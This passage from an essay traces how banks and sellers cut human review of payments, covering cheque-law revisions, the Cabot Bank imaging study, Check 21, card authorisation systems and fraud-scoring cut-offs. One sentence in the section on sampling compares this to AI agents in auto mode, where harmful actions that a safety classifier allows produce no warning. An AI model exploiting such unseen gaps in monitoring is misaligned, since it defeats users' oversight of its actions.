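Customers already had a duty to read their statements, but that duty mattered more once banks had less need to read cheques. Under the revised section, customers must examine their statements with reasonable promptness and report any forgery that a reasonable reader would have found. After a reasonable time of up to 30 days (14 under the older code), a customer who has not done so can lose the right to a refund for later forgeries by the same person. A customer who has not reported a forgery within a year loses the claim altogether, however careless the bank was.

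The reasoning behind this is sound, though limited. The customer knows which payments are genuine, and the drafters pointed out that prompt reporting stops a series of forgeries. In the Illinois case, someone other than the forger could have saved most of the money by reading the first statement.

But the revision also let banks give customers less to read, because they no longer had to return the cheques themselves. A statement was enough if it listed each cheque's number, amount and date of payment. The drafters chose these items because a computer could get them from the line of magnetic ink without anyone examining the cheque. The payee's name was not in that line. Customers who kept a record of their cheques could compare it with the list, and the drafters openly favoured these customers over those who kept no record, because this kept costs down. They allowed for some cases in which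 the list would not be enough. If a thief changed only the payee's name, a customer who saw only the list could not reasonably have discovered the change, and would keep the right to a refund.

The new rules would have favoured the bank in the case of the Wilder Binding forgeries. The December statement already contained forged cheques. If it arrived in early January, the company would have had until early February at the latest to report them. Because it did not tell the bank until July, it would normally have borne the losses from Daniels's later forgeries up to that day. To recover any of that money, it would have had to prove that the bank had not used ordinary care. The bank could have replied that its procedures did not require it to read small cheques and that other Chicago banks worked the same way. Even if a court had found the procedure unreasonable, the company would have recovered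 only part of the money.

The bookkeepers at Wilder and Putnam controlled the statements that were supposed to expose them, and Warburton removed his forged cheques from the envelope and replaced them with genuine ones. These cases show a weakness in relying on the customer when the customer is a company, because the person best placed to forge its cheques may also be the one who reads its post. They do not show how often customers miss forgeries, since a customer who spots the first one has little reason to go to court.

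### Who should pay for the decision not to look

The New Jersey Law Revision Commission, the state's official law reform body, supported most of the revision but objected to this part. In its *Report and Recommendations Relating to Articles 3 and 4* (1992), the commission accepted that leaving signatures unread might be commercially reasonable, but argued that the bank should bear the cost because the bank makes that decision. It surveyed the state's banks and found that losses from forged signatures were small and that banks already treated them as an expense of automation. In many forgeries, though, one can find some small act of carelessness by the customer, so the new rules could shift many losses from banks to customers.

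The commission proposed a narrow amendment under which a bank could go on paying cheques by machine, but could not blame a customer for making a forgery easier if an examination would have revealed it. Customers would still have to read their statements. The proposal is milder than the Oregon decision, which made the bank pay even for forgeries that the bank said no examiner could have caught. It also puts the cost of skipping the examination on the bank, which saves money by skipping it. Its practical weakness is that the two sides would have to argue afterwards about what a clerk would have noticed.

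Ellis and Dow wanted to go further, arguing that in almost every case the only thing a bank can do wrong is fail to examine the cheque, so excusing that failure excuses nearly all fault by banks. They proposed that banks should bear the whole loss on any forged cheque under 500 dollars, whatever the customer had done, because neither side gains from a lawsuit over so little and banks can insure against the loss. Above 500 dollars, courts would divide the loss by fault, and banks would have a duty to examine signatures.

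They did not think this would make customers careless, because a customer cannot know in advance how large a forged cheque will be. That answer works for a stolen chequebook but is less convincing for a dishonest bookkeeper, who could write dozens of cheques for 499 dollars while the employer, with nothing to lose, ignored the statements. The drafters' case for the customer's duty is strongest in that situation. Their cost argument is weaker, because a bank that has to refund forgeries can still use the machine and spread the losses over all its customers.

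Zekan (1992), in *Comparative Negligence Under the Code*, also criticised the revision but considered its nationwide adoption inevitable, and so recommended separate legislation to protect consumers. By 2013 every state except New York had enacted the 1990 revision, according to the sponsor's memorandum for New York State *Senate Bill S5901* (2013).

### New York kept the older code

That bill would have aligned New York's law with that of other states, but it never got out of committee. The state later modernised other parts of its commercial code. A further set of amendments, mostly about digital assets, took effect in June 2026. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026) that they had been adapted to the state's own versions of the articles on cheques and bank collections. New York has therefore still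 not adopted the 1990 definition, and the older text behind the Putnam decision remains in force there more than thirty years after it was replaced elsewhere. That text has less practical effect than this suggests. The 2013 memorandum cited as a problem that parties to banking transactions chose another state's law where they could, or settled the allocation of losses by contract.

Banks had stopped reading small cheques before the 1990 revision, so the revision cannot explain why they stopped. Western Bank made its decision before the forgeries of 1980, and Oak Park was using its 1,000-dollar threshold by 1983. Ellis and Dow cite earlier reports, but these conflict. One writer claimed in 1969 that large banks had given up examining every signature about forty years before, while a survey published in 1970 found that nearly all banks still checked most signatures. The courts disagreed about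 the practice. The drafters of the revision later accepted it, and left customers to bear more of the cost when their own checking failed.

A stricter law might not have made banks start reading cheques again. The Illinois appeal court expressly allowed banks to leave cheques unread if they paid for the forgeries, and the New Jersey survey suggests that many could easily have afforded to. Western Bank was saving about 200,000 dollars a year in review costs. Refunding customers would still have been cheaper than rehiring the reviewers, unless the reviewers would have caught forgeries worth more than that each year.

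## The items left for people after automation

A bank that lets a computer pay its small cheques still needs people to handle the exceptions. The customer may have stopped the payment, the account may be closed or short of money, or the cheque may be large enough that the bank wants somebody to check the signature. By the 1990s, the employees who handled these cheques probably did most of the human review of cheques that remained at a large bank.

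In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied what happened to jobs in two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, when it began to photograph its cheques. Over 15 months from April 1998, they held 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers, and spent about ten hours watching the work in each department. For the period before the change, they relied on trade journals, the bank's records of productivity and wages, and the memories of six interviewees who had been there for more than twenty years.

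Cabot was one of the twenty largest banks in the country, and its customers deposited 2.8 million cheques a day. A department downstairs processed the deposits. About 3 percent of the cheques needed individual attention and went upstairs to a second department. Clerks there compared signatures only on cheques above $2,000.

### Downstairs: reading the amounts

More than thirty years after ERMA, a person at Cabot still had to read the amount on every cheque. An operator took out the staples, turned the cheques the same way up, typed in each amount and checked that the total matched the customer's deposit slip. If it did not, the operator looked for the mistake. In 1994 the bank installed cameras that made a digital image of both sides of each cheque, and software that read the amount from the image. By 1999 the software could read the amount on about 57 percent of the cheques.

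The bank divided the rest of the operator's job into three narrower ones. Preparers, who were paid $9.51 an hour, removed staples. Keyers typed the amounts that the software could not read. Fast keyers saw only the figures and, if unsure, passed the image to slower keyers, who looked at the whole cheque and compared the figures with the amount in words. A third group traced deposits that did not add up. According to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, the bank needed 67 workers for every million cheques before the change and 53 afterwards. The department still grew, from 67 people in 1988 to 148 in 1998, because Cabot had bought other banks and had nearly three times as many cheques to process.

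Keyers therefore saw at least part of about four cheques in ten, but they were not judging whether the payments were genuine. The fast keyer did not need to see the signature. The slower keyer compared the words with the figures, but only when the figures were hard to read. As under ERMA, a cheque with clear figures that disagreed with the words would normally have gone through, and if the deposit slip repeated the figures, the total would have balanced.

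The software made two kinds of mistake. It rejected some amounts it had read correctly, which took a keyer a few seconds, and it accepted some it had misread. Autor and colleagues note that the second kind was particularly expensive, because an employee or a customer had to find the error later and correcting it took a lot of work. The bank adjusted the software to minimize the total cost of processing. SRI's engineers had faced the same choice with magnetic digits, and in both cases the cheapest setting let some errors through for other people to find.

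### Upstairs: one clerk for each account

In 1994 the bank's exceptions department had 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day, or 100 each. About 65 percent of the staff dealt with overdrafts, 15 percent with orders to stop a payment and 15 percent with signatures, and the rest carried boxes of cheques from desk to desk. A signature clerk found the customer's card in a file, compared it with the cheque and, if they differed, filled in a form. The clerk often had no authority to stop the payment, so the cheque could pass through three or four levels of staff before it reached someone who did.

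Each clerk saw only part of a case. A customer short of cash might write cheques to several creditors and then stop them all to gain time. One of these cheques could count as an overdraft, a stopped payment and, if it was large, a signature to verify. Three clerks then had to find the same cheque in a large box, and the bank sometimes charged the customer two fees by mistake. One manager recalled that people "checked their brains at the door", and 30 percent of the staff left every year.

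The vice-president in charge wanted to do more than speed up the search for paper. His managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their jobs, and the clerks said the bank should divide the work by customer instead of by type of exception. After 80 hours of training, each clerk took over every type of exception for a block of accounts. The bank began this before the cameras were ready, and to the managers' surprise, by the end of 1995 it needed only 530 people to handle the same 65,000 exceptions. A year after the images arrived, it needed 470.

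The reorganisation thus accounted for 120 of the 180 jobs saved, and the technology for the other 60. That split depends partly on which change came first. If the images had come first, they would have ended the searches for paper while three clerks were still looking for the same cheque, and the technology would have accounted for more of the savings. Autor and colleagues also think that managers may have found the reorganisation worth the trouble only because they knew imaging was coming. Still, the department shrank by 28 percent while people went on making the decisions and the computer replaced the carrying of boxes.

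By the end of 1996 each clerk handled about 138 exceptions a day, or one every three and a half minutes in an eight-hour day. Earlier, clerks had nearly five minutes for each exception, but they spent much of that time looking for paper. The New York clerks in the Putnam case had at most four seconds for each cheque.

The merged job also required more judgement. A clerk who saw an order to stop a payment could now anticipate a mistaken overdraft on the same account. Managers found that this ability to "see the whole picture" was hard to teach, so they began asking applicants to describe problems they had solved, which favoured people who had been to college. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, adjusted for inflation. The first figure excludes the more senior fifth of the staff and the second seems to include them, so the actual rise may have been smaller. Some other banks installed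 the same technology and kept the narrow jobs, so Cabot's managers chose to create the better job.

Cabot is only one bank, and it was among the first to use imaging, so its managers may have been unusually willing to experiment. They also supplied the productivity and wage figures, which the researchers could not check against an independent source, though the wages matched what employees remembered. A more serious gap for studying review is that the figures count exceptions handled, not forgeries caught. Clerks who could see a whole account probably made better decisions, but the study did not measure this.

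### Why people went on moving paper

Cabot had images of its cheques from 1994, but it still had to send the paper to other banks. GAO's *Check 21 Act* (2008), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that to collect on a cheque, a bank had to present the original to the paying bank, unless the paying bank had agreed to accept something else. To stop moving paper, a bank would have needed agreements with nearly all the others. State rules also let customers demand their cheques back every month, and two thirds of Cabot's customers did. Cabot therefore employed people to pack up cheques it had already photographed. Autor and colleagues expected many of these jobs to disappear if the rules changed.

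These rules preserved jobs but little review, because a packer had no reason to read a signature and no power to refuse a payment. Customers did benefit, because they could check more on a returned cheque than on a printed list.

Congress had already told the Federal Reserve in 1987 to consider requiring banks to stop moving paper cheques, according to the findings that open the later Act, printed in the U.S. Code (2016). But cheques were still travelling by air in September 2001, when the government grounded all flights after the terrorist attacks. The Atlanta Fed recalls that air traffic stopped for three days, during which its staff arranged road transport and divided the work among the Federal Reserve's 45 cheque offices.

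The Federal Reserve kept paying banks for the cheques they deposited, though it could not yet collect the money from the banks that owed it. The amount paid out but not yet collected is called float. English writes in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* that float had averaged 766 million dollars a day that year and rose to 28 billion. The Richmond Fed puts the peak at more than 47 billion.

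The attacks also disrupted electronic payments, although an extract in Conversable Economist's *How digital check imaging is saving 3 billion per year* (2012) describes these as unaffected, in contrast to the cheques. Telephone and data lines in Manhattan were damaged, and English reports that the number of payments on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic system for transfers between banks, fell by more than 40 percent on the first day. Some bankers read their payments over the telephone to staff at the New York Fed, who entered them by hand. People could replace a broken data line in this way, but they had no quick substitute for the planes that carried the cheques.

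The Federal Reserve then asked Congress to change the law. The Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act (Check 21) passed in 2003 and took effect in October 2004. It created the substitute cheque, a printed copy of both sides of the original with the same legal force, but did not require banks to accept images. A bank in California could now send an image across the country to be printed near the paying bank. Paying banks could still insist on paper, and many did at first, but they could no longer insist on the original. In June 2008 they received about 852 million images and 283 million substitute cheques.

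The Federal Reserve cut its cheque offices from 45 in 2003 to 15 by September 2008. In June 2007 it had chosen four regional sites that it expected to keep until at least the middle of 2011 (Federal Reserve, 2007), but in November 2008 it announced that there were now too few paper cheques to need four sites. Atlanta stopped processing paper in February 2010, which left only Cleveland. By then, almost 99 percent of the cheques the Federal Reserve processed were images, up from none when the Act took effect, according to the Federal Reserve (2010).

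Check 21 was only part of the reason the Federal Reserve closed cheque-processing offices. CU Times' *Feds plan to close nine check processing centers* (2004) reports that the first plan, from February 2003, months before the Act passed, was to go from 45 offices to 32. Customers were already writing fewer cheques, and the national total fell from 37.6 billion in 2003 to 33.1 billion in 2006. Federal Reserve staff hours spent on cheques fell from 2.1 million in the last quarter of 2001 to 1.3 million in the last quarter of 2007. GAO found no overall saving by then, because the Federal Reserve was running paper and electronic systems side by side and paying to close offices. Humphrey and Hunt (2012) found in *Getting Rid of Paper* that the move to electronic processing eventually reduced the Federal Reserve's cost per cheque.

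GAO also asked banks about fraud and concluded that images and substitute cheques had made little or no difference to their losses. This makes sense if the people who moved the paper, like the Boston clearing clerks of 1953, had not been looking for forged signatures.

Federal Reserve staff still resolve 23 common kinds of discrepancy between banks, such as an error in the amount one bank has charged another. In the Federal Register (2025), the Federal Reserve asked the public whether it should invest in its ageing cheque systems, simplify them or largely wind them down. One possible simplification was to resolve only the errors it had caused and leave banks to settle the rest among themselves. The same number of errors would still need attention, but bank employees would handle more of them. In November the Federal Reserve (2026) announced changes to "streamline and adjust" its cheque services.

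### What the exception clerk never sees

At its best, exception handling gives a difficult case to a trained person who has time to think and can see the rest of the account. That may be better review than a bookkeeper in 1950 could manage at one account every fifteen seconds. But about 97 of every 100 cheques at Cabot never went upstairs. Lorine Daniels's forgeries in Illinois were all for amounts too small for Cabot's clerks to compare the signatures. Cabot would have paid them too, as long as the account held enough money and nobody had stopped the payments.

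Better clerks can't make up for forgeries that a bank's rules and software fail to flag. Suppose that the rules and software flag 40 percent of forged cheques, and that clerks review only flagged cheques and recognise 60 percent of the forgeries among them. Together they stop 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, of all forgeries. If training raises the clerks' success rate to 90 percent, the total rises to 36 percent, and even perfect clerks would stop only 40 percent.

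The clerks can't discover this limit from their own work, either. They can count how many flagged cheques turn out to be genuine, so the bank can see whether it is flagging too many, but they can't count the forgeries that nobody flagged. The bank learns about those from customer complaints or by examining a random sample of the cheques it has passed.

Sampling is an expensive way to find forged cheques. At the rates assumed earlier, one forgery in 10,000 cheques and 25 cents a look, the bank would spend 2,500 dollars on average to find one, so it is much cheaper to wait for the customer to notice it on a statement. Someone using an AI agent in auto mode has a similar problem, since a harmful action that the classifier allows produces no warning. To find it, the user would have to review all the actions the classifier allowed.

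## Card payments: telephone approval, automatic scoring and the remaining reviewers

In the 1960s, nobody at the bank looked at small card purchases before they went through, much as an exceptions clerk doesn't see unflagged cheques. A clerk had to approve larger purchases by telephone. Over the next two decades, computers replaced most of those clerks and extended the check to small purchases as well, whereas automating cheque processing left most signatures unread.

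### Floor limits and the telephone

The review threshold for a card purchase is called a floor limit. The term comes from department stores, where staff on the sales floor could approve a credit purchase up to a set amount and had to telephone the finance department about anything larger. Stearns explains that the limit depended on the shop and the card. In a general shop, it was usually 50 dollars, or 100 dollars if the card had a star printed on the front. Airlines and hotels had higher limits.

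If the shop and the customer used different banks, the clerk at the shop's bank put the shop on hold and telephoned or telexed the customer's bank. A second clerk there looked up the account in a printed binder and checked a handwritten list of purchases approved since the last printing. Estimates from the time put the average wait at between five and twenty minutes. Chuck Russell, who later ran Visa, recalled waiting that long over a 35-dollar purchase.

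Banks cared about these purchases because they guaranteed payment. If a shop followed the rules, the customer's bank paid it even when the card was stolen, whereas a shop that took a bad cheque lost the money. The bank would have liked to check every purchase, but the clerks and telephone calls would have cost more than it earned on a small sale, and the delay would have driven customers back to cash. The same reasoning applied to the cheque threshold, except that with cards the customer's wait at the counter also mattered.

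Shops often avoided the call even when the rules required it. Some asked for cash or a cheque instead, some judged customers by their appearance, and some wrote down an old approval code, knowing the bank was unlikely to notice.

For purchases below the floor limit, the only protection was a list of bad card numbers. Banks mailed warning postcards to shops where a stolen card might turn up, and the Visa system later printed a weekly booklet. Shop staff were supposed to look up every card, but the list was long and dense, and checking a customer's card against it could seem insulting. If a shop accepted a listed card, the customer's bank could make the shop bear the loss by reversing the payment, which is called a chargeback. In the late 1960s a chargeback required a manual audit, and many banks were already behind with their ordinary paperwork.

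Thieves soon worked out the limits and could spend nearly 1,000 dollars in twenty purchases of 49 dollars each without a telephone call. Banks were mailing cards that nobody had asked for, and postal workers stole many of them. A thief could use such a card for a week or more before the bank saw the first sales slip, and for over a month before the customer, who had never known about the card, got a statement. Some dishonest shopkeepers submitted small purchases on stolen cards and split the money with the thief.

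Nobody knows how much this cost, because banks did not have to disclose fraud and disliked doing so. One industry newsletter estimated that fraud on bank cards rose from 140,000 dollars in 1967 to 2.2 million in 1969, though several people Stearns interviewed doubted its figures. Federal Reserve studies put bank card losses of all kinds at 12 million dollars in 1967 and 115.5 million in 1970.

### Computers begin to answer

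When computers first began approving card purchases, people still answered the telephone. At National Data Corporation, an Atlanta firm that processed card payments for banks, operators typed the details of a purchase into a terminal, and a computer applied rules that the bank had chosen. Most banks refused a card only if it was on a list of bad cards. Others had the computer track how much each customer could still spend and what they had bought in the past seven days. The average approval took 22 seconds. The operators needed less skill than the earlier clerks because they did not have to judge anything.

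Credit Systems Incorporated, which served banks in four Midwestern states, went further in early 1971. A shop could enter a purchase on a touch-tone telephone and hear a recorded approval, but the system never played a recorded refusal. If the computer could not approve a purchase, it passed the call to a person, who looked at the account and decided. In *Automating Authorization*, Stearns (2011) speculates that the company may have wanted a person to confirm any decision that might embarrass a genuine customer, or may have thought a recorded refusal would seem too impersonal.

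Terminals in shops were faster still. In June 1971, a New York service called Omniswitch tested some that took only 15 seconds, and it added a delay so that shop staff could keep up. But these systems served only certain banks, and approving a purchase on another bank's card still took several minutes.

National BankAmericard Incorporated, the association of banks that later became Visa, built a system called BASE to solve this problem. It cost 3 million dollars, started limited operation on 4 April 1973 and ran around the clock from 1 May. A central computer in California used the first few digits of the card number to identify the customer's bank, sent the request there and returned the answer. Approval time fell from four or five minutes to 56 seconds.

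BASE delivered approval requests electronically, but at most banks a clerk still had to answer them. Only four banks had connected their own computers to it at the start. At the others, the request appeared on a screen and a clerk looked up the account, sometimes in the same printed reports as before, and typed a reply. At many banks, requests were too rare for anyone to sit watching the screen, so the association persuaded the manufacturer to add a bell. With a clerk involved, an approval took about a minute and a half. Replacing the second telephone call therefore accounted for most of the time saved on these purchases, and removing the clerk saved only about half a minute more.

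The central computer made some decisions itself. When a bank did not reply in time, BASE approved or refused the purchase according to rules the bank had set, and reported the decision to the bank afterwards. It also held a list of favoured customers whose purchases it always approved without contacting the bank.

| Method | Typical approval time |
|---|---|
| Telephone and printed accounts, late 1960s | 5 to 20 minutes |
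| Operator with a computer, National Data Corporation, about 1971 | 22 seconds |
| Shop terminal, Omniswitch, 1971 | 15 seconds |
| Another bank's card, just before BASE | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Another bank's card, BASE with a clerk deciding, 1973 | about 90 seconds |
| Another bank's card, BASE with a computer deciding, 1973 | 56 seconds |
| Shop terminal on an ordinary telephone line, 1980 to 1981 | 20 seconds |

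Stearns gives figures for the next stage of automation, though not for the cost of a single approval. BASE II, which replaced the mailing of sales slips between banks in 1974 and 1975, cost 7 million dollars. The association estimated that it saved members 14 to 17 million dollars in its first year. BASE II also helped against thieves who stayed below the floor limit, because the customer's bank saw their purchases the next day instead of a week later.

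### A terminal on the counter

Faster approval alone did not extend review to small purchases. After BASE opened, the association abolished the limit below which a shop's bank could approve a purchase without contacting the customer's bank. Shops' floor limits, below which they needed no authorisation, also fell. But in 1980 only 12 to 15 percent of purchases involving two banks went through authorisation, because the rest were still below the shop's floor limit.

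To check them all, shops needed a machine that could read the card. The American Bankers Association had endorsed the magnetic stripe in 1971, but the stripe was easy to copy. In 1973 a subsidiary of Citicorp, which had spent more than 30 million dollars on a rival technology, offered prizes to students at the California Institute of Technology for ways to defeat it. *Business Week* described copying devices from the contest that cost as little as 25 dollars to build.

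The association's experts replied that people should judge the security of the whole payment system, not just the card. If every purchase passed through the network, software would soon detect unusual purchases on a copied card, and the records would show which shop had copied it. Their defence of a weak card relied on automatic checking of every purchase, which did not yet exist. Visa adopted the stripe anyway, and in 1979 made it compulsory for cards issued after 1980.

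Early terminals cost between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars and needed a dedicated telephone line, so small shops could not afford them. Visa specified a terminal that would cost less than 500 dollars and use the shop's ordinary line, and tested 800 of them from June 1980 to December 1981. The terminals checked every purchase and refused more than 10,000 that the old procedures would have allowed, or about one per terminal every six weeks. Shops recovered over 3,000 cards, and chargebacks against the shops fell by 82 percent.

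These figures come from Visa's own report on a project it wanted to expand. Some of the refused customers may have reached their credit limit rather than committed fraud. But the terminals could hardly have caught so many bad purchases if the floor limit had already been stopping them.

Visa encouraged shops to buy terminals by reducing a fee on the purchases they checked with them. The large card-issuing banks disliked this because the fee was part of their income. They were also content with the printed list, which gave them grounds to make shops pay for fraud. Dee Hock, Visa's head, kept the proposal off the agenda of a board meeting in Bermuda in 1982 and raised it only after enough of its likely opponents had left for their flights. The remaining directors set a target of having 80 percent of purchases between banks authorised within five years, which took seven years to reach.

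Card approval was easier to automate than cheque review because the human reviewers had been checking different things. A bookkeeper compared signatures, which early computers could not read, so that check could not be automated along with the bookkeeping. The telephone clerk never saw the card or the customer, and only looked for a number in a list and compared an amount with a balance. A computer could do that just as well for a five-dollar purchase as for a 500-dollar one. Once a check cost almost nothing, there was little reason to exempt small purchases with a floor limit. The shop assistant was the one who could see the customer's signature, and none of these systems improved that check.

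### From a score to a decision

A list of stolen cards doesn't help until the owner notices that the card is missing, and a credit limit doesn't help much if the owner has plenty of credit. Fraud scoring addresses both problems by estimating the chance that someone other than the cardholder is making each purchase. It has used neural networks since the 1990s.

The software first turns the purchase into features, which are facts expressed as numbers. CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017) lists many features that online sellers use, such as whether the address matches the one on file for the card, what the customer has ordered before, how many orders have come in quick succession, and whether the device is familiar.

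It then combines the features into a score. In a simple invented model, every order starts at −6. The software adds 1.5 if the address does not match, 1 if the device is new and 2 if this is the third order within an hour. It converts the total, *z*, into a probability with the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>).

An order with none of these warning signs has a total of −6 and about one chance in 400 of being fraudulent. An order with all three has a total of −1.5 and an 18 percent chance. A neural network works on the same principle but passes the features through several layers of sums, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. A new device might matter a lot if the goods are going to a new address but hardly at all if they are going to the customer's home. In both kinds of model, software adjusts the weights until the scores fit past purchases whose outcome is known.

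Finally, the seller chooses two cut-offs. The software accepts orders below the lower one and declines orders above the upper one, and a person reviews those in between. The best cut-offs depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose that on a 400-dollar order the seller loses 300 dollars by accepting a fraud and 100 dollars of profit by declining a genuine customer. A review costs 4 dollars, and the reviewer makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If *p* is the chance of fraud, the average costs in dollars are:

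- accept: 300*p*
- decline: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- review: 4 + 0.1 × 300*p* + 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 14 + 20*p*

Review is cheaper than accepting an order when *p* is above 5 percent, and cheaper than declining it when *p* is below about 72 percent. At 18 percent, accepting costs 54 dollars on average, declining costs 82, and review costs less than 18, so the order should go to a person.

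On a 20-dollar order, the two losses might shrink to 15 and 5 dollars while a review still costs 4. Review is then never the cheapest choice, whatever the value of *p*. The software should accept the order if the chance of fraud is below 25 percent and decline it otherwise. So even a seller whose software scores every order has good reason to keep something like a floor limit for its human reviewers.

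The example also shows two ways human review can shrink. The range between the cut-offs narrows if review becomes more expensive relative to the mistakes it prevents, and fewer scores fall within that range if the software gets better at separating good orders from bad. A new kind of fraud that the software can't clearly distinguish from good orders would put more scores in that range and so increase review.

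### Who pays for fraud, and how the software learns

The software is trained on records of which past purchases were fraudulent, and much of that information comes from chargebacks. When a cardholder reports an unfamiliar purchase on a statement, the bank refunds it and, if the seller is liable, recovers the money through a chargeback. The seller can then record the order as fraudulent, and treat orders that nobody disputes within a few months as genuine. Customers' reports exposed forged cheques too, but in card payments they also help to train the software that assesses later purchases.

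The law gives the companies involved a strong reason to use this information. According to Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a summary of the history of the Visa card, a 1970 US law banned the mailing of unrequested cards and limited the cardholder's liability for fraud to 50 dollars. Banks and sellers therefore bore most of the loss, and they were also the ones that could improve the checks. By contrast, the 1990 revision of the cheque rules let a bank save money by not examining cheques and still leave part of the loss with a careless customer.

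Online, sellers bear most of the losses from fraud. For *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* (Mattei and Inhofe, 2024), the research firm Datos Insights interviewed 200 midsize and large sellers in the United States and Britain. Fraud claims averaged 31.2 cents per 100 dollars of online sales. Sellers paid 24.9 cents of this, or about four fifths, and banks paid the rest. This helps explain why so many of the remaining reviewers work for sellers rather than banks.

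Chargebacks are an imperfect record of fraud. They arrive weeks late, and some are false because the customer really made the purchase. In Cybersource's *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022), sellers surveyed worldwide believed that 16 percent of fraud disputes were false in this way. If the software treats false disputes as thefts, it learns to score legitimate-looking orders as risky.

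An order the software declines can never produce a chargeback, so if the customer was genuine, the seller may never find out. Some sellers deliberately accept a few orders that look fraudulent to see whether anybody disputes them. Among sellers that tracked mistaken refusals, Mattei and Inhofe found that 16 percent of American ones and 24 percent of British ones did this. More relied on customers who tried again successfully or got in touch to complain.

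Mistaken refusals may cost sellers more than fraud. Mattei and Inhofe estimate that sellers wrongly decline orders worth 1.51 percent of their annual sales, about six times what they lose to fraud. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a lost sale costs the seller only the profit and some customers will have bought the item another way. But with a profit margin of 25 percent, even the lost profit would be about one and a half times their fraud losses. Sellers also tend to underestimate the problem. Fifty-three percent thought they wrongly declined less than 1 percent of orders, but the researchers calculated from the sellers' own data that only 34 percent did.

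### How many online orders people still read

An online seller can hold an order for a few hours before sending the goods, which gives a reviewer time that a clerk answering a shop terminal would not have. The reviewer may look up the delivery address, check the customer's earlier orders or telephone the customer. In 2010, 41 percent of North American sellers used software that collected this information on one screen, according to CyberSource's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag* (2011).

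The longest record of how often this happens comes from surveys that the same company commissioned. The company, which Visa owns, sells automatic screening software, so it benefits if sellers see manual review as slow and expensive. In its press release, it called manual review effective but expensive and suggested that better automatic screening would save money.

The surveys do not show a consistent decline in manual review. Sellers in the United States and Canada reviewed 22 percent of online orders in 2008 and 20 percent in 2009, according to MarketingProfs, and CyberSource gives 17 percent for 2010. But Security Magazine's *E-Retail Fraud Rate Hits a Record Low in 2011* (2012) reports 24 percent for 2010 and 27 percent for 2011, using figures from the next survey.

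The lower figures are averages for all sellers, counting those that never review an order as zero, while the higher ones cover only sellers that review some orders. In 2010, 72 percent of sellers reviewed orders, and those sellers reviewed 24 percent of their orders. Multiplying the two gives 17 percent, which matches the figure for all sellers. The same calculation can fill some gaps in the record.

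| Year of survey | Sellers that reviewed any orders | Orders reviewed, among those sellers | Orders reviewed, among all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | not given | not given | 22% |
| 2009 | 72% | about 28% (calculated) | 20% |
| 2010 | 72% | 24% | 17% |
| 2011 | 75% | 27% | about 20% (calculated) |
| 2016 | 79% | 25% | about 20% (calculated) |

On either basis, review fell in 2010 and recovered in 2011. Digital Commerce 360 reports 27 percent for 2013 and 29 percent for 2015 without giving the base, though the figures fit better with the sellers that reviewed orders. Comparing the 17 percent for 2010 with the 29 percent for 2015 would therefore suggest a large rise in human review that probably never happened. CyberSource's figures for 2016 are close to those for 2011. Each survey asked a different group of a few hundred companies, so changes of two or three percentage points may not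 mean much.

A later survey, from the end of 2021, covered 1,060 sellers in four world regions. Cybersource reports that they reviewed 18 percent of orders, down from 20 percent a year earlier. The 18 percent figure seems to exclude the quarter or so of sellers that did not review orders or did not know how many they reviewed. If so, it should be compared with the higher set of figures, and it suggests a decline since 2016. But the earlier surveys covered only North America, so the change of region may explain some of the difference.

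All these averages also give small and large sellers equal weight. In 2015 sellers with online revenue of 100 million dollars or more reviewed 8 percent of their orders, while those with less than 5 million reviewed 41 percent. A year later the figures were 8 and 47 percent. Suppose a large seller with a million orders reviews 8 percent of them and a small one with 10,000 orders reviews 47 percent. The average of the two rates is 27.5 percent, but only 8.4 percent of all the orders are reviewed. Since large sellers handle far more orders each, the chance that a person reviews a given online order is probably much closer to the large sellers' figure.

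Digital Commerce 360 attributes the difference in review rates between large and small sellers to the more sophisticated tools that large sellers can afford. If those tools become cheap, small sellers may start to review as small a share of their orders as large ones do. Human review would also decline if large sellers grew at the expense of small ones, even if no seller changed its methods.

### What reviewers decide

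Reviewers accept most of the orders they see. They accepted over 70 percent in 2010, 82 percent in 2015 and 89 percent in 2016, and at the end of 2021 they declined only 12 percent. CyberSource took the high acceptance rate as a sign that sellers were reviewing more orders than they needed to.

A high acceptance rate alone does not show that sellers review too many orders. In the example of the 400-dollar order, review is worth its cost whenever the chance of fraud is above 5 percent, so a sensible seller could accept well over nine in ten of the orders it reviews near that cut-off. Accepting an order can also be useful work. Without a reviewer, the seller in the example would decline every order with a chance of fraud above 25 percent, even though most of those between 25 and 50 percent would be genuine. A reviewer who accepts one of these genuine orders saves a sale. To judge whether sellers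 review too much, one would need to know how many frauds the reviewers caught, how many good customers they kept and what their time cost.

The rise in acceptance could still be a warning. Better software might have been sending reviewers harder cases, or reviewers might have become used to approving orders. Sellers could tell which by comparing chargebacks on orders that reviewers accepted with chargebacks on similar orders that weren't reviewed.

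Sellers have long wanted to reduce manual review, mainly because of the wages, but between 2009 and 2021 the wish to cut back was much more obvious than any actual cut. In 2009 they spent 51 percent of their fraud budgets on review staff, according to MarketingProfs. Only 13 percent expected to hire more reviewers in the following year, and only 9 percent expected to have fewer. In the survey at the end of 2021, 60 percent wanted to reduce or stop manual review, though only 12 percent planned to stop.

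Some reviewers may also have moved to other companies. Mattei and Inhofe found that 73 percent of American sellers used an outside firm to manage fraud in 2023, up from 56 percent a year earlier. All of these sellers still bore the losses themselves, but 61 percent said they were likely to switch to having the outside firm bear them. That firm would then have the strongest reason to decide how much human review was worthwhile. It might worry less than the seller about turning away good customers, unless the contract also made it pay for mistaken refusals.

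### Automatic refusals under European law

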